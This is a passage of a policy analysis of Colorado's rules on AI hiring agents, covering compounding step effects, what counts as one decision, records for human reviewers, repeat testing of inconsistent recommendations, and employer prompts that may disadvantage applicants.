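Examining the steps separately would also understate their effect. If each of the six reduces a person's chances by 5%, the company could truthfully describe each step as minor, but together they reduce those chances by about 26%, since 0.95 to the power of six is about 0.74.

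Treating the process as one decision works much better here. The applicant asks for one review, and the reviewer considers all the steps together. CCIA raises a related question about whether every payroll cycle, schedule or performance evaluation in ordinary workplace software is a separate decision with its own 30-day period. It would prefer a single annual or periodic notice. That may be enough to tell employees that the company uses the software, but someone who loses shifts in January shouldn't have to wait until December for an explanation. The Platform Work Directive's phrase "a set of decisions" is a better model, under which the person could ask about a particular week or month.

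However, an agent's process may have no clear end. It might send follow-up questions to 40 promising applicants and never write to the others, so nobody formally rejects them. The law could treat anyone who has heard nothing by a certain date as rejected.

The reviewer also needs a record of what the agent did. A person can read 30 steps but would need software to review 3,000. The August draft barred covered software from helping with a human review. Crenshaw objected to this ban, and AFSA asked for an exception for tools that only gather and organise evidence. That exception is risky for an agent's records, because selecting the five most relevant steps already involves a judgment about what mattered. The reviewer should at least be able to open the full record.

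A rule limited to fully automated outcomes would cover an agent that rejects people by itself, even if a manager had approved its plan for all 1,000 applicants with one click. It wouldn't cover an agent that prepares files for a recruiter who then reads them properly. This gap is bigger for agents than for scores, because the agent chooses which questions to ask and therefore what evidence the recruiter has. For example, an applicant can't explain a career break if the agent never asks about it.

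Duties on the system also remain useful, and agents need a repeat test that fixed scoring formulas don't. The company can submit the same application ten times. If the agent recommends it only six times, the result depends partly on chance, which a reviewer couldn't discover from one file.

SIFMA wants Colorado to confirm that a company doesn't take on a developer's duties merely by writing prompts or connecting a vendor's system to its own. That seems fair for most software, but an employer might tell an agent to prefer people who can start immediately, which would put applicants with long notice periods or care duties at a disadvantage. The vendor wouldn't know about the instruction, so its tests couldn't detect the effect. The employer would have to test the agent with that instruction in place.
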